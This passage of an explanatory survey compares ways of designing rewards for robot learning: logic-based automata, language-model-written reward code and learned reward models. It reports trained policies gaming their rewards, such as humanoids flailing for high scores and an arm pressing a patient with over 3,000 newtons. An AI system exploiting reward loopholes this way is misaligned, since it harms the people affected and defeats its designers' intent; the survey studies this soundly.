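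A *finite-state automaton* needs much less memory. It is a diagram in which each node stands for a stage of the task and each arrow has a condition for moving to another node. The scanner task needs three nodes: "not scanned", "scanned" and "done". Software can translate a formula into such a diagram. The policy receives the current node as an extra input, which gives it the memory that an ordered task needs.

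Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019), in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, turned the diagram into a reward. At each step, the program calculates the robustness of the condition on every arrow that leads onward from the current node, and gives the robot the highest value:

$$r_t = \max_{i}\, \min_{j}\; \rho(s_{t+1},\, p_{ij})$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the $j$th predicate in the $i$th way of moving on. In one example, a robot must visit region A or B, then region C, and always avoid region D. The reward first draws it towards the closer of A and B, then towards C. If the next move depends on something the robot can't influence, such as whether a customer has arrived, the reward penalises movement so that the robot waits.

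In the five-step trajectory above, leaving out the lamp, the rewards are −15, −3 and 2 up to the scanner, then −7 and 3. Because the reward falls when the node changes, waiting can give a higher return than moving on if there is no bonus for finishing. Suppose 100 steps remain and the arm waits half a centimetre outside the scanner's zone. It receives −0.5 per step, or −50 in all. If it enters the zone instead, it receives 2 once and then −88 on the way to the shelf, starting 25 cm away and moving 2 cm per step, for a total of −86.

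The robots in the published experiments did move on despite this incentive, but a reward derived from a formula evidently still needs to be checked. Li and colleagues warn that their reward may work less well if the diagram contains loops, and they suggest potential-based rewards as the remedy.

*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduces a related idea, the *reward machine*, which attaches rewards to the arrows. The algorithm learns a separate set of value estimates for each node and updates all of them after every step. So if the arm happens to carry the cube past the shelf while still looking for the scanner, it also learns something about the later stage.

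### Two nearly identical rewards

A more direct test of an automaton against a staged reward came from Li, Ma and Belta (2018), in *Automata Guided Reinforcement Learning With Demonstrations*. A Baxter arm had to visit a red, a green and a blue disk, in that order in one task and in any order in the other. The researchers trained it in simulation, with and without 50 human demonstrations per task. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, out of a maximum of 100:

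| Reward | Demonstrations | Fixed order | Any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | Yes | 36.5 | 34.3 |
| Automaton | No | 35.7 | 34.1 |
| Hand-written | Yes | 100 | 93.2 |
| Hand-written | No | 99.6 | 95.5 |

The hand-written reward led to slow learning and solved neither task in the time allowed. This is not strong evidence for automata, because the two rewards are similar. In the fixed-order task, the automaton's reward at each stage is 5 cm minus the distance to the next disk, and the hand-written reward uses the same expression.

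The hand-written reward is −2 whenever the arm has visited the disks out of order, although the logic formula allows the arm to pass over a disk early as long as it returns later. As printed, the reward is also −2 after the arm has visited all three disks. Unless the episode ends there, the arm would earn more by stopping just before the last disk.

The other differences lie outside the reward. The policy trained with the automaton received the current stage as an input, while the one trained with the hand-written reward apparently received only the arm's joint angles and the disks' positions, which don't indicate the next disk. The automaton version also began its episodes at random stages, so the arm could train on the last disk before it had learned to handle the first. Li and colleagues attribute most of the speedup to these two features, and a designer could add both to a hand-written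 reward with a few lines of code.

The study therefore shows that memory and varied starting points matter, but not that a formal language produces a better reward. Li and colleagues concede that, with enough work, a well-shaped reward would speed up learning. They say this work "grows quickly with the complexity of the task", but they didn't measure it.

### Cooking hot dogs

The 2019 study applied the method to a much longer task. One arm turned on a grill, cooked a sausage, put it in a bun, added ketchup and turned the grill off. A Baxter robot served the hot dog once a customer had arrived. The automaton for cooking had 22 nodes and 43 edges, and the one for serving had 8 nodes and 22 edges. Training in simulation took six hours for cooking and three for serving, and the policies then ran directly on the physical robots.

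Li and colleagues also used the automaton for safety. Some arrows lead to nodes from which the robot can no longer complete the task, for instance after a collision. A filter changed each command only as much as needed to keep the robot from following those arrows. The filter prevented accidents and also improved the final policies, partly because episodes no longer ended early.

Another addition was a list of general facts, such as that a gripper can't be open and closed at the same time. The software used these facts to delete impossible arrows. Deleting them helped more with serving, which has many branches, than with cooking, which is mostly a fixed sequence.

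The study compared its method with versions that lacked the filter or the list of facts, and with two methods that imitate demonstrations. Given 200 demonstrations per robot, neither imitation method could cook a hot dog, though one occasionally managed to serve one. Neither the paper's baselines nor its list of supplementary material includes a hand-shaped reward. The study therefore shows that a reward derived from a formula can teach a long task, but not that it does so better or with less effort than a hand-written one.

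The paper does provide good evidence that the automaton makes failures easier to locate. Because the policy takes the node as an input, the researchers could start the robot at any stage and measure how often it got to the next. Reaching was easy and picking things up was harder. Turning the grill on and off took longer to learn, because the predicate for it changes only when the switch flips, so the arm gets no reward for coming close. The designer can then start more episodes at the difficult stage. With an ordinary staged reward, the designer would have to build this test separately.

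In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) automate part of this diagnosis. Their specification is a tree of subtasks. A program divides each attempt into segments that match the subtasks, identifies the subtasks the policy is bad at, and shifts the reward towards them. They tested the method on six specifications.

### Later comparisons

*Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari et al., 2026) offers a stronger test against hand-written rewards. A vision-language model watches a video of the task and writes formulas in *signal temporal logic*, which is similar to the logic described above but puts a time limit on each operator. The formulas at first contain no numbers. The system then fits the thresholds and time limits to 70% of the robot's successful trajectories and uses the rest to discard formulas that those trajectories violate.

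Short formulas provide a reward at every step, based on the robot's last few moments. A longer formula covers the whole task and gives a one-time reward for each new stage, so the robot can't collect it repeatedly. The table compares this with the dense rewards supplied with four manipulation tasks:

| Reward | Succeeded at some point | Still successful at the end |
|---|---|---|
| From the video | 85.8% | 67.0% |
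| Supplied dense reward | 81.5% | 59.5% |

The lead is small but useful, and this time the comparison is with rewards that other people wrote. But unlike a dense reward, the method needs successful robot trajectories before training starts, so someone must already have made the robot do the task by other means. The formulas also aren't fewer than the terms they replace. For *PushCube*, the system used seven formulas, while ManiSkill's hand-written reward has three terms. Somebody also has to set the balance between the short-term and long-term rewards.

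Most other work in this area compares specification methods with each other or with no shaping. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation by Jothimurugan (2023), presents SPECTRL, a language whose compiler builds the memory and a shaped reward from a description of the task. The dissertation's experiments compare SPECTRL on seven specifications with two other specification methods, including truncated linear temporal logic, and with an unshaped version of SPECTRL. Bozkurt and colleagues compare their automaton with rewards based on robustness and report higher satisfaction rates for the automaton.

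SPECTRL's successor, DiRL, divides the specification into a graph of subtasks. It trains a separate policy for each subtask and searches the graph for the route most likely to succeed. If one route has two steps with success rates of 90% and 50%, and another has two steps with 70% and 80%, the second is better because its overall success rate is 56% rather than 45%. Jothimurugan argues that the amount of training that earlier methods need grows rapidly with the size of the specification, partly because they train a single network for the whole task.

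Researchers have mostly compared reward machines with sparse rewards. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses a foundation model to write the machine and tests it on five Meta-World tasks, including putting a puck on a shelf. The researchers removed the benchmark's dense reward, then compared a sparse reward alone with a sparse reward plus the machine. Reaching a high success rate took "more careful hyperparameter tuning". The paper does not compare the machine with Meta-World's own dense reward.

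A formula can also supply a potential instead of the whole reward. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020) gave a simulated cleaning robot the advice "always keep the human visible", because people tend to leave trash. The potential is highest where the robot can be sure of following the advice. Following it rigidly would leave trash in other rooms, but with the potential the robot still learned the best policy, and did so faster than without shaping. It didn't learn the best policy when the researchers forbade it to break the rule. Here too, the researchers didn't compare their method with a hand-written potential.

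### Where the work goes instead

The toast specification has no weights, but it has more than 20 other numbers. The table, the toaster and the slot are each a box with six limits, which makes 18, and the thresholds for an open and a closed gripper make 20. This doesn't count the limits on the gripper's angle and the normalisation. The hand-written reward has three weights, a 3 cm threshold, and the positions of the slot and the toaster.

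The 20 numbers may still be less work, because an engineer can find the edges of a toaster with a ruler, whereas finding a good $c_2$ takes training runs. If that holds in general, writing a specification saves computing time but requires a modest amount of measuring. Nobody in these studies timed the work, though, and Li and colleagues note that learning to write specifications well takes practice.

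The choice of logic affects how many numbers the designer has to choose. In signal temporal logic, a designer who wants a robot to put a beer in a fridge has to decide how long the robot may take to open the door, place the bottle and close the door. If one limit is too short for the robot's motors, no policy can satisfy the formula. For this reason, truncated linear temporal logic makes such limits optional.

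Predicates also need sensors. The hot-dog robots relied on a motion-capture system to track the plates, the grill and the ketchup, and on a camera to recognise a finished hot dog. A shaped reward would need the same sensors. A yes-or-no predicate, such as whether the grill is switched on, has the same exploration problem as a sparse reward. The designer can replace it with a gradual measure, such as the angle of the switch or the distance to it, but this is a form of reward shaping.

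The minimum and maximum cause difficulties of their own, because the reward can change abruptly when a different predicate becomes the weakest. Smoothing them helps learning but can turn a failure into an apparent success. A common smooth version of the maximum is

$$\frac{1}{k}\ln\big(e^{ka} + e^{kb}\big)$$

With $k = 5$ and two predicates that both fail by 0.1, the log-sum-exp approximation of the maximum gives about +0.04, which wrongly indicates that at least one predicate is satisfied. Atasever and colleagues use a different smoothing formula that always keeps the correct sign.

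Automata can grow quickly with the number of sub-goals. For five sub-goals in any order, the diagram needs a node for each of the 32 combinations of completed sub-goals. If the robot might complete several in the same step, there are 211 arrows between the nodes. Specifying that it can complete only one at a time reduces this to 80. With ten sub-goals there are 1,024 nodes, and even the reduced diagram has 5,120 arrows. Li and colleagues suggest keeping several small automata instead of a large one.

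Finally, a formula can be precise and still wrong. In the three-goal task, the researchers wanted the arm not to return to a goal it had visited. Read literally, their formula requires the gripper to stay outside the goal from one step after entering it, so an arm that takes two steps to cross the goal violates the formula. An early version of the paper also has a maximum where the toast formula needs a minimum, which would allow the robot to hit the table or the toaster as long as it didn't hit both. This is probably a misprint, since software generated the actual reward, but the same mistake would be easy to miss in a hand-coded reward.

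A formula can be correct but insufficient. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to keep returning to its charging station, which can satisfy the instruction by never leaving. The robot also needs an ordinary reward for useful work, and the survey lists combining such a reward with a formula as an open problem. Combining them requires somebody to decide how much the work matters relative to the rule, which is the kind of balancing that specifications were meant to avoid.

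The survey also reports that for almost all objectives in linear temporal logic, which covers behaviour that continues forever, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a finite amount of experience. Suppose one grip never drops the cube and another drops it once in a billion steps. Over an endless run, the second is certain to violate "never drop the cube", but a million steps of practice will almost certainly show no difference between them. Episodes of fixed length avoid this problem. For longer-running tasks, the survey suggests a version of the logic that discounts the distant future, much as a discount factor does for rewards.

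## Having a language model write the reward, or learning it from data

A formal specification still needs an engineer who can write one. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models to write reward code from a plain-language description of the task and revise it after each round of training. Others train a neural network to recognise progress on the task instead of using reward code.

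### The loop, automated

This line of work began with Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2023. It runs the engineer's design loop without the engineer:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code for it, without the reward that came with the task. It writes several reward functions as Python programs.
2. The software discards programs that don't run.
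3. A standard algorithm trains a policy on each remaining reward.
4. The software scores each policy by the task metric and keeps the reward that produced the best one.
5. The language model receives that reward, its score and a record of how each term changed during training. It writes a new batch, and the loop repeats.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one such round on Meta-World's button-press task. The model wrote eight rewards from the same description, and all eight ran without errors. After a million training steps, the best policy pressed the button in 89% of episodes and the worst in none. Each reward was used to train only one policy, so chance in training may account for part of the spread.

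The spread in reward quality helps explain why the loop works. Suppose each reward, whether written by an engineer or a language model, has a 25% chance of being good. A batch of eight then has a 90% chance of containing at least one good reward. The model therefore doesn't have to be a better designer than an engineer who tries only one reward, as long as there is enough compute for eight training runs.

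### A model that watches the robot

Eureka's feedback is numerical, so a policy that throws a package to its destination can look the same as one that pushes it there. The Reward Design Agent, which Lee and colleagues published in June 2026, addresses this by using a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text.

The model first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes rewards with a term for each one. After policies have been trained on these rewards, the model receives frames from three episodes of each policy and scores every subtask as failed, partly done or done. The reward with the highest average score goes into the next round. The model may also reword one subtask before it revises the reward.

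In one example, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a box, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact. The robot learned to lean its torso against the box and shove. The language model's analysis pointed to weak hand contact, and the revised reward multiplied the term for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. This is a stage gate, similar to those engineers write by hand.

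The policy was already delivering the package early in the search. A second model, which rated videos against the instruction, gave the early behaviour 0.30 out of 1, the final behaviour 0.68, and Eureka's policy 0.28.

### How the hand-written rewards compared

Lee and colleagues tested four kinds of reward on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four from HumanoidBench, a benchmark for simulated humanoids. The human dense rewards were the ones supplied with each benchmark. The table gives success rates, averaged over three random seeds:

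| Tabletop task | Sparse | Human dense | Eureka | Reward Design Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube; pull a cube | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poke a cube; pick up a cube; stand a peg upright | 0 to 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Place a sphere | 0 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stack two cubes | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Push a T-shaped block | 0 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Pull a cube with a tool | 0 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
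| Roll a ball | 0 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Insert a peg | 0 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Plug in a charger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| **Average of all 12** | **0.17** | **0.74** | **0.87** | **0.90** |

The human rewards did almost perfectly on seven of the 12 tasks. Nearly all of Eureka's lead over them comes from two tasks, rolling a ball and inserting a peg. On the other ten, Eureka and the human rewards are about equal on average.

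The difference between Eureka and the Reward Design Agent is too small to mean much. The agent's 0.67 on three of the tasks probably means two of three seeds worked. A search that succeeds 80% of the time will still fail at least once in three runs about half the time.

The number of stages in a task doesn't predict where the human-written rewards failed. Stacking a cube requires the arm to reach, grasp, place and release, and it succeeded 99% of the time with the human-written reward. Rolling a ball needs no grasp, yet the arm succeeded only 37% of the time.

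The humanoid results were much worse for the human rewards:

| Humanoid task | Sparse | Human dense | Eureka | Reward Design Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Deliver a package | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Open a door and go through | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Basketball layup | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0** | **0.05** | **0.52** | **0.42** |

The human-designed rewards almost never worked. Lee and colleagues give the human average as 0.08 in their text, but their results for the individual tasks average 0.05.

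Eureka succeeded more often than the agent here, but its policies followed the instructions less closely, with an average rating of 0.47 compared with the agent's 0.70. These ratings should be treated with some caution because, on the basketball task, the rating model gave the agent's policies a perfect 1.00 even though none of them scored a basket. Lee and colleagues report that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it, another case of an early stage's reward term interfering with a later stage.

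### Whether the human rewards had a fair chance

Lee and colleagues trained every policy with SAC, for the same number of steps per run. They say that all methods also had the same number of candidates, but don't explain what this means for a reward that never changes. It could mean 20 training runs with the best one kept, or just one run per seed.

Each of the agent's policies could also begin from the best policy of the previous round, so by the fifth round a tabletop policy could have 250 million steps of training behind it instead of 50 million. This head start probably explains little of the gap, because Eureka averaged 0.87 without one, and adding one raised its success rate on two test tasks only from 0.50 to 0.55.

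Unequal tuning is a more serious problem. The search kept the rewards that worked best with this version of SAC, these settings and this amount of training. The human rewards came straight from the benchmarks, and Lee and colleagues don't mention adjusting them. Since a reward can overfit to the algorithm its designer used, the human rewards may be at a disadvantage if they were tuned for a different learner.

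An engineer allowed 20 training runs might well have fixed the ball-rolling reward. When 12 graduate students revised a benchmark's cabinet reward in a short session, five of their versions beat the original. A benchmark's reward is therefore a poor guide to the best reward people can write, although it fairly represents what someone gets by downloading one.

### From 0.74 to almost nothing

The fall from 0.74 on the tabletop to 0.08 or less on the humanoid looks like direct evidence for Lee and colleagues' claim that complex tasks make hand design impractical, but much more than the complexity of the task changed:

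| | Tabletop tasks | Humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Arm at a table | Humanoid that must also keep its balance |
| Training steps per policy | 50 million | 10 million |
| Simulations running in parallel | About 2,000 | 16 |
| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Candidates per round of search | 4 | 8 |
| Source of the human rewards | ManiSkill | HumanoidBench |

A reward that would have worked after 30 million steps counts as a failure if training stops at 10 million. The human-written rewards were fixed, but the search could adapt to the shorter runs by discarding rewards that led to slow learning. It also had twice as many candidates per round to choose from.

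The automated methods also did much worse on the humanoid: Eureka fell from 0.87 to 0.52 and the agent from 0.90 to 0.42. The human rewards fell further, which is equally consistent with the claim that complexity especially hurts hand-designed rewards and with one benchmark's rewards being poorly suited to this learner. Four tasks are too few to tell which is right. A proper test would keep the robot, algorithm and training budget fixed, add one sub-goal at a time, and let people revise their rewards as often as the language model does.

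### What a search costs

Each tabletop search had five rounds of four candidates, with 50 million steps per candidate:

$$5 \times 4 \times 50{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

On a physical arm that acts 25 times a second, a billion steps would take about 15 months without a break. In a simulator running about 2,000 copies of the task at once, Lee and colleagues needed 20 to 40 hours on one graphics processor. A humanoid search used only 400 million steps, but its simulator was slower and it took 240 to 360 processor hours.

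Searching for a reward this way still costs much less than paying an engineer to write one. At an assumed price of $2 per processor hour, a tabletop search costs $40 to $80 and a humanoid search $480 to $720, plus the language model's fees. ManiSkill's developers spent more than a month on their cabinet door reward. Even if they were working on it for only a quarter of that month, their time cost far more than either search.

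Using fewer candidate rewards per round saves money but loses much of the benefit. On the charger and package tasks together, the agent's success rate was 0.20 with one candidate per round, 0.51 with two and 1.00 with eight. An engineer who writes one reward at a time and waits for each result is also testing one candidate per round, the least effective of these settings.

People still have to do some preparation. Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions for the humanoid tasks themselves, because HumanoidBench has none. For the charger task, the language model also received a summary of the simulator's functions, with warnings about which ones to avoid. The search also needs a simulator that already contains the task. The study doesn't include the hours this preparation took, so the saving in designer time is plausible but unmeasured.

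### Getting it right the first time

Another way to reduce the work is to skip the search. In *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025), Turcato, Iovino and colleagues had GPT-4 write the reward once, along with the conditions for success and failure.

Turcato and colleagues found that a language model usually picks sensible reward terms but may give them poorly balanced weights. In their example, SAC had to move a point across a plane towards a target, with a reward of $-d + b$, where $d$ is the distance to the target and $b$ is a constant bonus. It learned the task well with $b = 1$ but much less well with $b = 10$. They explain that the larger bonus makes all positions look nearly the same, since a difference of 0.1 in distance is small next to a reward of 10.

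Their remedy is to take the most important weight out of the language model's hands. A fixed formula sets the reward for success:

$$R_F = 10\,T\,\max\Big(\sum_k b_k,\; 1\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the maximum number of steps in an episode and the $b_k$ are the bonuses at that moment. With 50 steps and bonuses that add up to at most 1, finishing earns 500, while loitering for the whole episode earns at most 50. Waiting one more step gains at most 1 and, with a discount factor of 0.99, reduces the value of finishing by 5. The formula therefore removes the incentive to loiter, which engineers otherwise have to check for by hand, at least if the bonuses are as high at the moment of success as at any earlier step.

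Turcato and colleagues still require the user to describe success and failure in some geometric detail, because a language model has trouble working out the geometry of a task from code. They trained policies for one-armed and two-armed tasks in simulation and demonstrated them on a physical robot.

### Six methods on equal terms

Many groups have proposed improvements to Eureka's loop, usually testing them with their own tasks, language models and training code. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark that runs these methods in a common program. Its developers compared six of them on 21 simulated tasks, using Claude Opus 5 to write all the rewards. Five of the six methods trained 40 policies per search, usually for a million steps each.

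REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines good ones, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. The Reward Design Agent did best on the fourth, two humanoid tasks. Otherwise, no method was consistently better than another. The sixth method, CARD, trained only four policies per search, a tenth of the training the others used. It did worse than they did, but by less than one would expect from that difference.

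BIRD's developers also switched 30 individual design choices on and off. Only four clearly helped:

- using the policy from the point in training where its return was highest, not the one from the end
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model
- ranking the rewards by task success
- including the last four exchanges in the language model's instructions

The other 26 had small or uncertain effects. They included giving the language model tips on reward engineering, showing it the simulator's source code and splitting the task into subtasks. Several were the developers' own ideas. The developers combined a few simple choices into two new methods that ranked above all six published ones, and the ranking held on tasks they hadn't used for development.

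Later rounds of revision brought less and less improvement. The developers think this is because the language model mostly adjusts weights after the first round and seldom changes the reward's structure. They also tested Eureka with 16 candidates on each of ten Meta-World tasks. On seven tasks, generating the candidates all at once or over several rounds made little difference. On three harder tasks, including inserting a peg, a single round of 16 did worst, so the feedback between rounds helped there.

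The successful rewards didn't converge on the human-written ones. The developers measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. This distance shrank significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task, and grew in ten. Being closer to the human-written reward didn't predict a better policy either. These results are consistent with the formal definition of the reward design problem, in which a reward's quality depends only on the policies it produces.

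For a time, the developers tested every candidate reward before training by checking that it gave a scripted expert more reward than a policy that moved at random. None of the roughly 600 candidates failed, which made the test useless as a filter but is some evidence of the code's quality. The test would probably have caught a distance term with the wrong sign, a mistake that two of the 12 students made. But a reward can pass by ranking the expert above random motion and still rank some unwanted behaviour above both.

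BIRD compares automated methods with each other. It also trained some policies on the benchmarks' own rewards, but only to measure the distances between rewards, and didn't score those policies against the automated methods. It therefore provides no evidence on whether language models write better rewards than people do.

### High scores and strange behaviour

Two of BIRD's developers watched 257 video clips and rated how fully each policy completed its task and how natural the behaviour looked. They didn't know which method had produced each clip.

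On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 clips earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward. The robots flailed their way forward in these clips, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To show that the problem wasn't peculiar to the trained policies, the developers scripted two policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place, which earned about as much reward. In a task where a robot arm scratches a patient's itch, one high-scoring policy pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg.

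People wrote the rewards that these policies exploited. On the humanoid tasks, most of the methods used the benchmark's own hand-written reward to decide which candidates to keep, so the search indirectly optimised that reward and found its loopholes. Automating the reward therefore still requires somebody to get the task metric right.

Only two people rated the clips, and both were involved in the research. They agreed well on whether a policy had done its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on whether it looked natural (0.54). Of the 75 clips they rated as largely successful, 11 looked clearly unnatural, and these were concentrated in certain tasks.

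A vision-language model is an imperfect replacement for such raters. On poor policies, its ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as human ratings were. On good policies, its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly double its error elsewhere, so it is least reliable when the search compares good candidates. Video also can't show some failures, such as an arm pressing too hard. The developers found by looking for themselves that some camera angles hid the outcome and some task descriptions were wrong.

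*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how the robot moves. Its example is a four-legged robot that is told to trot but pulls itself along with its front legs and drags the back ones. The system keeps every reward it has tried, with the resulting policy and a description of the video, so it can return to an earlier reward when a revision makes things worse. Across seven walking and running tasks, a video model rated the resulting behaviour 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.56 for the best of five other automated methods. People preferred the system's results in 51 to 63% of paired comparisons.

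On some of these tasks, results varied widely between methods. When the instruction was to canter, Eureka's policy matched the gait 0.8% of the time, while policies from three other methods, including Sadikoglu and colleagues' own, matched it about 70% of the time.

### Learning a reward from successes and failures

A designer can also train a neural network to supply the reward. One established approach is to train a classifier to distinguish an expert's demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, and to reward the robot for behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's. This can produce a good policy, but once the robot behaves like the expert, the classifier can no longer tell the two apart and its output settles at one half for everything. It then no longer provides a useful reward, so training a second robot means starting again.

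Mu and colleagues designed DrS to produce a reward that other robots can reuse. Its classifier separates successful attempts from failed ones, a distinction that holds no matter how good the policy becomes. DrS gives higher rewards to states that often lead to success than to states typical of failures.

For a task with several stages, DrS trains one classifier per stage. The designer writes a yes-or-no test for each stage, such as whether the gripper is holding the object. The software sorts attempts by the furthest stage they reached. The classifier for stage $k$ then learns to separate the attempts that got past that stage from those that didn't. The reward is

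$$R = k + \tfrac{1}{3}\tanh\big(D_k(s')\big)$$

where $k$ is the current stage and $D_k(s')$ the output of its classifier for the state the robot has just reached. The second term lies between −0.33 and 0.33. While the robot is in stage 1 it earns between 0.67 and 1.33, and in stage 2 between 1.67 and 2.33, so a later stage always earns more. This is the same structure of separate levels as in a well-built staged reward, with the classifier replacing the hand-written progress terms.

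DrS should also help with a problem that hand-written terms caused in the brick-stacking study, where the arm learned a grip that earned the full grasping reward but made stacking impossible. Under DrS, attempts with such a grip would never get past the grasping stage, so the classifier would learn to give it a low reward.

### How the learned rewards compared

Mu and colleagues learned a reward on one set of objects and then used it to train new policies on others. They went from 74 objects to about 1,600 for picking and placing, from 10 to 50 for turning taps, and from four to six for opening cabinet doors. They compared the results with those from ManiSkill's human-written rewards, using SAC and five random seeds.

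The learned rewards did about as well as the hand-designed ones on the first two kinds of task but not on cabinet doors, so the long work on the cabinet reward did improve results. A reward based only on the number of the current stage had limited success, and two earlier methods of learning rewards failed on all three kinds of task. One of these learned only from recorded data, and the new policies exploited errors in its reward.

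The designer has much less to do. For the cabinet doors, Mu and colleagues wrote two tests in seven lines of code with one adjustable number, instead of more than 100 lines with over 20. But the stages are still necessary. With two stages instead of three, the pick-and-place reward trained new policies more slowly, and with only one it couldn't train them.

DrS moves some of the work elsewhere. Somebody has to train a policy on the first set of objects before the reward exists, which is worthwhile only if enough other tasks can use the reward. The experiments also used 100 to 200 demonstrations per kind of task, recorded from policies already trained with reinforcement learning, and training those policies also required a reward. Demonstrations are optional in DrS, but these results don't show how well it works without them or without that earlier work.

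### Rewards from camera images

DrS mostly relied on exact positions from a simulator, which a physical robot doesn't have. *Learning Dense Rewards for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example of a reward learned from two cameras and a force sensor. A simulated arm started from a finished insertion and worked backwards, trying random movements and following those that best retraced a single demonstration in reverse. This produced many images labelled by how far they were from completion. A neural network learned to turn each image into a number from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, which became the reward.

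Wu and colleagues' experiments include a small test of how task difficulty affects a hand-written reward. The same arm and algorithm had to put a peg in a hole with 2.4 mm of clearance and a USB plug in a socket with 1 mm. A hand-written reward based only on distance did reasonably well with the peg but much worse with the plug, which also has to be at the right angle. The learned reward did better on both. This comparison is better controlled than the one between an arm and a humanoid, but the two tasks differ in precision rather than in the number of sub-goals. Wu and colleagues did not test the obvious next step, adding a term for the plug's angle to the hand-written reward.

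Newer vision-based reward models are meant to cover many tasks with one network. ReWiND (2025) uses demonstrations to learn a reward that depends on a written instruction, then uses that reward to adapt policies to other tasks without demonstrations of those tasks. Lee and colleagues object that such models need carefully chosen data, are hard to correct when they go wrong and are too slow for large simulations.

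Whether the speed of a reward model matters depends on whether the robot trains in simulation or on hardware. Suppose the model takes a hundredth of a second to score one image. Scoring all 50 million steps used to train one tabletop policy in simulation would take almost six days, while the whole training run takes an hour or two with reward code. A physical arm that acts 25 times a second takes only 90,000 steps in an hour of practice, which the model could score in 15 minutes.
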